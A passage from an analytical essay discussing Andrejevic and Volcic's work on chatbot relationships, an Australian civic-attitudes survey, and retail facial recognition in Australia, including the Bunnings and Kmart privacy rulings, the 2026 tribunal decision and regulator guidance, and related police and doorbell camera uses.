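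The comparison with dogs answers the complaint about projection well. But the definition of reciprocity is very broad, as Banks more or less admits by calling it minimalist. A chess program also responds to each move. Banks also addresses only part of the question of control. The user and chatbot shape the conversation together, but the company that runs the chatbot decides its personality and can withdraw it altogether. Banks cites a study of the #Keep4o backlash, in which users protested against losing a particular OpenAI model. Their exchanges with the model had been real, but they had very little say over whether those exchanges could continue.

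Andrejevic's idea of enclosure describes that situation better than "parasocial" does, because enclosure involves an owner who sets the terms. Banks therefore has a good case against the word "parasocial", but it doesn't address worries about who controls the machine. Banks accepts that such concerns are legitimate, and objects to a label that suggests the relationship is unreal.

### News and civic attitudes in Australia

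Andrejevic and Volcic also study trust through surveys, as part of a project that began in December 2022. They designed one survey with their Monash colleagues Isabella Mahoney and Fae Gehren, and the polling company Essential Research ran it online in November 2024. The 2,046 respondents were representative of Australian adults by gender, age and location, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Essential Research's *Mapping civic disposition, media use and affective polarisation* (2024) defines "civic disposition" as a score based on 18 questions about trust, civic identity, civic values and political engagement, including whether there is such a thing as a common good. Each answer scores from 1 to 5, so totals can range from 18 to 90. The average was 63.5.

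People's scores differed according to where they got most of their news. Monash University's *Monash study maps civic values, media use and affective polarisation* reports that almost 60% of those who relied on social media were in the bottom half of the scale, compared with 63% of those who relied on commercial television. Those who relied on non-commercial radio did best, with 67% in the top half. People with the highest scores used an average of 7.6 sources a day, compared with 4.2 for those with the lowest.

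Some of this difference comes from the scale itself. One question asks whether the government should fund public broadcasters such as the ABC, and another asks whether mainstream media report accurately. People who rely on the ABC for their news presumably tend to say yes to the first, which raises their score. Support for business regulation and publicly funded healthcare also raises the score, which may partly explain why Labor and Greens voters scored well. Recalculating the results without these questions would show how much of the difference remains.

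People with high or very high scores were more likely than those with low or very low scores to use social media for at least three hours a day (22% compared with 17%). Age doesn't easily explain the link between low scores and getting news from social media, since people under 35 were the most likely to get their news there and were also more likely than average to score highly. The survey cannot show whether platforms weaken civic values or attract people who already hold them less strongly. Andrejevic concludes that more accurate information may not be enough for people who are unwilling to test their opinions. The four researchers published another paper in 2025, *No Media Literacy without Civic Literacy*.

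The survey has little to do with smart cameras, and it covers trust in journalists, experts and government, whereas *Pandemic Lessons* was mostly about trust in strangers. But it allows a rough check on one claim in that paper, which linked conspiracy theories about vaccines to a refusal to recognise that people depend on each other. Essential Research asked whether drug companies and doctors were concealing that vaccines cause autism, which they do not. Similar shares of high and low scorers believed the claim (22% and 24%), but 58% of high scorers said it was false, compared with 34% of low scorers. Another 42% of low scorers were unsure.

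## Cameras in shops, cities and homes up to 2026

In 2022 the Australian consumer group CHOICE read the privacy policies of 25 large retailers and asked them whether they used facial recognition. Three appeared to be using it: the hardware chain Bunnings, the department store Kmart and the electronics retailer The Good Guys. Bunnings confirmed it, but the other two did not reply, so CHOICE relied on their policies.

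Blakkarly (2022) reports in *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology in stores* that CHOICE staff also visited some of the stores. At the entrances of Kmart and Bunnings, they found small signs that most shoppers would miss. CHOICE had surveyed 1,034 households that March and April, and 76% did not know that retailers were using facial recognition. Three in four worried that companies would use the data to build customer profiles for marketing or profit.

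Andrejevic told Blakkarly he was concerned that the notices were too hard to see and that Australia had no clear rules on what shops could do with the technology. A shop might use it for security now and add marketing to its terms of use later.

### Bunnings and Kmart

Bunnings ran facial recognition in 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. In *Bunnings breached Australians’ privacy with facial recognition tool*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the federal privacy regulator, said the system had probably captured hundreds of thousands of faces. The system's watchlist held people with a record of violence or crime in the stores. According to OHS Reps' *Bunnings wins appeal to use facial recognition*, the system alerted staff when a face matched, and they were to act and to inform relevant colleagues and the police. It deleted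 every face that did not match.

At Bunnings, the software sorted everyone who came in, but a person carried out the response, which gave staff a chance to catch a false match before they approached anyone. Bunnings is therefore a weaker case of an operational enclosure than the shop with the locking doors.

Sivell and Grassi (2025) explain in *From cameras to compliance* that Kmart used facial recognition in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to target refund fraud. The purpose matters in Australian law. The Privacy Act treats a face as sensitive information when a company uses it for automated identification. The company then needs each person's consent unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as a serious threat to someone's safety or suspected unlawful activity. A shop has a better claim to an exception if it scans everybody to stop axe-wielding customers than if it does so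 to stop false refunds.

The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled against Bunnings in 2024 and Kmart in 2025. In OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025), she found that Kmart had collected sensitive information without consent or a valid exception and had not taken reasonable steps to tell customers. Kmart's case was still before the Administrative Review Tribunal in July 2026.

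### What the tribunal decided

Bunnings also went to the tribunal, which reviews government decisions. On 4 February 2026 the tribunal sided with Bunnings on the main point, accepting that it could scan customers without their consent. OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the regulator's guidance of 29 July, sets out the reasoning paragraph by paragraph under three tests.

The first is suitability, meaning whether the system dealt with the problem. The tribunal found that it did, because staff who knew a past offender had arrived could remove the person early. This led to fewer violent incidents than confronting people after a theft or threat. Known offenders were only a small share of all offenders, but the tribunal still saw a benefit in avoiding serious incidents and in staff feeling safer. It also thought human checks dealt adequately with the risk of false matches.

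When the tribunal considered alternatives to facial recognition, it gave weight to the fact that the shops are large, have several entrances, let customers drive in, and sell axes and drills that an attacker could pick up. DMAW Lawyers' *Bunnings, Biometrics and the APPs* lists the other measures the tribunal considered, including live monitoring of ordinary cameras, covert guards and photographs for staff to memorise. None could identify repeat offenders as consistently as facial recognition. The tribunal said facial recognition worked because "it could survey the facial features of nearly every person who entered".

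Andrejevic's 2019 paper also tied pre-emption to comprehensive surveillance, but the tribunal counted the wide coverage in the system's favour. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because if the aim is to recognise past offenders among everyone who walks in, only a system that checks everyone will do, and no alternative can pass. In its guidance, however, the OAIC tells retailers that an alternative need not achieve strictly the same result, only be a practical and effective means towards the same outcome.

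Proportionality, the last test, depended on how serious the problem was and how the system was designed. Bunnings recorded threatening or abusive behaviour in a store at least every two to three days. Its system held an unmatched face for about four milliseconds, and nobody could rebuild a picture of the face from the template.

Bunnings won only part of its case. The tribunal upheld the findings that the company had failed to notify customers properly and had lacked suitable policies and procedures. One Bunnings sign said that video surveillance "may include facial recognition", which left customers unsure whether it did. The company should also have carried out a formal written risk assessment, as the OAIC stressed on the day of the decision. Some reports give the impression that Bunnings won outright. Inside Retail, a trade publication, wrote that the tribunal "ruled that Bunnings did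 not break the law".

The tribunal also found that a company collects a face even if the image exists for only milliseconds in a computer's working memory. This matters to Andrejevic and Volcic's argument because they described a system that needs no lasting image. Australian law now covers such systems, and it protects shoppers who match nobody on the watchlist as well as the people on it.

Kind did not appeal the decision. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*, she told other retailers to treat it as "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

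### The guidance of July 2026

The new guidance says the Privacy Act neither bans nor specifically permits facial recognition, so each retailer has to justify its own system. According to the guidance, a shop should assess the risk before it switches the system on, and should ask whether a small branch in a shopping centre has the same problem as a warehouse with six doors. Inside Retail calls this assessment mandatory, but the guidance uses that word only for government agencies running high-risk projects. It says companies "should" do the assessment, treats it as a reasonable step towards complying with the Act, and strongly recommends publishing the result.

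Signs must state explicitly that facial recognition is in use and why, but they do not amount to consent, because a person who walks past a sign has not necessarily read it, understood it or agreed to it. This partly addresses Andrejevic's worry from 2022. A retailer that wanted to recognise shoppers for marketing could hardly claim a serious threat or a crime, so it would need real consent from each shopper, which a new line in the terms of use would not supply. Protection is weaker for security uses, because "unlawful activity" could cover a lot. The guidance tries to limit the term to very serious conduct, such as repeated theft, violence and abuse.

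The guidance also notes that advance notice can deter people who are thinking of committing a crime. A large sign therefore helps the shopkeeper both comply with the law and discourage crime, which makes the system partly panoptic again.

From 10 December 2026, companies must also explain in their privacy policies any use of a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Excluding someone from a shop might qualify, even if a guard makes the final decision with the program's help.

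### From one chain to the supermarkets

Coles and Woolworths, the two largest supermarket chains, have both tested the technology. Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) refers to "trials" by the two companies, which suggests cameras pointed at shoppers. But Inside Retail reported that Coles ran a "proof of concept" outside its stores with no customer or staff data, and that Woolworths ran a test at its New Zealand office. Coles said it had not decided on a rollout, while Woolworths would not say whether it was considering one for Australia. On that evidence, neither had built an enclosure by September 2026.

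On 1 December 2026, Bunnings announced it would introduce facial recognition across most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027 and Victoria from mid-2027. According to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026), Bunnings recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26. The OAIC said it had learned of the plan but had not approved it.

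Bunnings says it will use the system only to protect people and reduce organised crime and high-value theft. A match will alert the loss prevention team and store leaders in real time, and they will decide what to do. The system will delete an unmatched face within two seconds. That is still very short, but it could be 500 times as long as the four milliseconds on which the tribunal partly relied when it ruled on the earlier system. The two-second limit is unlikely to change the outcome by itself, but it shows why the guidance calls for a fresh assessment each time.

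Repeat offenders were responsible for 28% of violent or aggressive incidents between July 2021 and June 2026, according to Bunnings figures in an AAP report carried by the Kyabram Free Press. If roughly the same share applied to the 8,066 events of the past year, about 2,260 would have involved a repeat offender. The cameras could prevent at most that many, since staff may get an alert and still fail to stop an incident. Rita Matulionyte, a technology law scholar at Macquarie University, concluded that the "vast majority" of incidents would continue. She is right about the proportion, but preventing even half of those 2,260 would spare many shop workers a frightening day.

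Bunnings finished installing facial recognition in all its New Zealand stores in July 2026, and the company's own press release reported that 69% of staff said it had improved safety (Bunnings, 2026). That figure measures how staff feel, not the number of assaults. Comparing incidents before and after installation, and against stores that got the cameras later, would better show whether the system prevents violence.

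In the same AAP report, Lauren Perry of the University of Technology Sydney objected that millions of people would have their faces scanned so that shops could find a few. Bunnings can reply that it deletes nearly all the scans almost at once, but deletion mostly protects people against later misuse. It doesn't help a customer whom the software wrongly matches at the door, or one whom staff put on the watchlist after an argument in which both sides behaved badly. Matulionyte pointed out that it is often unclear who the offender in a dispute is. Watchlist entries last 24 months if the person does not offend again.

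### Rules, and the people who work there

In 2022, shortly after the CHOICE investigation, Andrejevic and Gavin Smith of the Australian National University argued for dedicated regulation of facial recognition. In *How should we regulate the use of facial recognition in Australia?*, Andrejevic accepted that the technology had possible benefits and was not going away, and he did not ask for a permanent ban. He objected that companies and police put it to use first and the public discussed the problems afterwards. Online tracking had become normal in that way, and he feared the same would happen in physical space.

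Later events support his view of the order in which these things happen. Bunnings had finished its trial before CHOICE publicised it, and the tribunal settled the main legal question more than four years after the cameras were switched off. This time, the company has at least announced its plans in advance and had detailed guidance to work from. But there is still no law written specifically for this use of cameras. Under the present law, the retailer defines serious harm, compiles the watchlist and is the first to judge whether its own system is necessary. A dedicated law could specify who may be put on a watchlist and how they can challenge their inclusion.

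Dedicated rules for facial recognition would not necessarily limit its use, and could increase it. South Australia's rules for gambling venues, for example, require any venue licensed for more than 30 gaming machines to use facial recognition to keep out people who are barred from gambling.

Shop workers appear in this debate mainly as people the cameras protect. Retailers have good reason to emphasise this, since a survey by the shop workers' union found that about a third of workers did not feel safe at work. But workers spend far longer in front of the cameras than customers do. Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch told Information Age that a shop could easily turn the same technology on its staff, to time their toilet breaks or measure their speed. This is a warning about what the equipment allows, as Bunnings has ruled out any other use. Few studies of retail technology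 include the views of staff. In *Workers in Transition*, Andrejevic and Podkalicka (2025) give this as their reason for interviewing employees of major retailers about digitalisation and automation. The interviews are part of a larger project with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Andrejevic led a survey on facial recognition technology of 2,006 Australian adults, conducted by Monash University and the Australian National University in April and May 2024. Only 15% supported its use in retail for "tracking and targeting shoppers", and 16% supported its use for tracking the location and productivity of workers, according to Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology*. Ninety per cent wanted to know when and where it was being used on them, and to have the chance to consent.

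The Australian Retail Council, which represents large retailers, commissioned its own survey from the polling company RedBridge. RedBridge questioned 2,021 voters through an online panel in October 2025, with quotas for age, gender, location and education. *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail* (Kelly, 2026) reports the council's figures that 81% supported using the technology to identify people who had threatened retail staff with a weapon, and 80% supported using it to identify people who had physically assaulted workers or customers.

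The samples are similar in size and both aim to represent the country, so the questions probably explain most of the gap. One was about shoppers in general and used the word "targeting", while the other was about somebody who had already pulled a knife on a cashier. A person can easily oppose the first and support the second. This pattern also appears within the Monash survey, where three quarters of respondents thought the police should be able to use facial recognition to identify a suspect, according to Information Age's *Australians don’t want to be monitored at work in shops*.

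A shop chooses to scan every customer without asking in order to find the few with a violent record, and neither of these questions describes that choice. Someone who wants to be asked for consent and also wants violent offenders identified cannot have both at a Bunnings. Almost three quarters of the Monash respondents said they knew little about the technology, so many may not have realised that the two conflict. A useful third survey would explain how the system works and then ask about that trade-off.

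### City streets

In 2022, Adelaide was adding facial recognition to its street camera network. The city council asked the South Australian police, who operate the cameras, not to use facial recognition until there were legal guidelines. When Andrejevic and Smith wrote about the case, the police had not replied to the council. The police had told the national broadcaster, the ABC, that no state law restricted facial recognition in investigations and that investigators would weigh the seriousness of each case.

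The council paid for the cameras but could not control their use, which another public body decided, so no single owner set the terms. The use the police described was also rather different from an operational enclosure. An investigator who searches last week's footage for a suspect is using the camera as a record, and nothing happens to people as they walk past it.

Western Australia has begun to test live facial recognition, in which police compare faces as people pass. Its government announced the trial, in central Perth and elsewhere, in June 2026 and says that all the deployments are overt. The retail council said the trial was a welcome step that could help protect shop workers from repeat offenders, so shops may well end up using what the police learn on the street.

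### At the front door

Householders, like shopkeepers, can use cameras to identify visitors. In December 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, began offering American customers a feature called Familiar Faces, which lets them name regular visitors and then tells them who is at the door. Householders mostly list friends and relatives, and the doorbell usually sends a message to a phone, leaving a person to decide whether to answer the door. But the doorbell also has to scan the faces of other visitors, such as couriers and neighbours' children, who have no more chance to refuse than shoppers do.

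The Australian guidance offers them little help because it deals with commercial and retail premises. Control is also divided, unlike at Bunnings. The householder chooses where to point the camera and whom to name, but the company supplies the software and can add a new kind of recognition to a doorbell installed years earlier.
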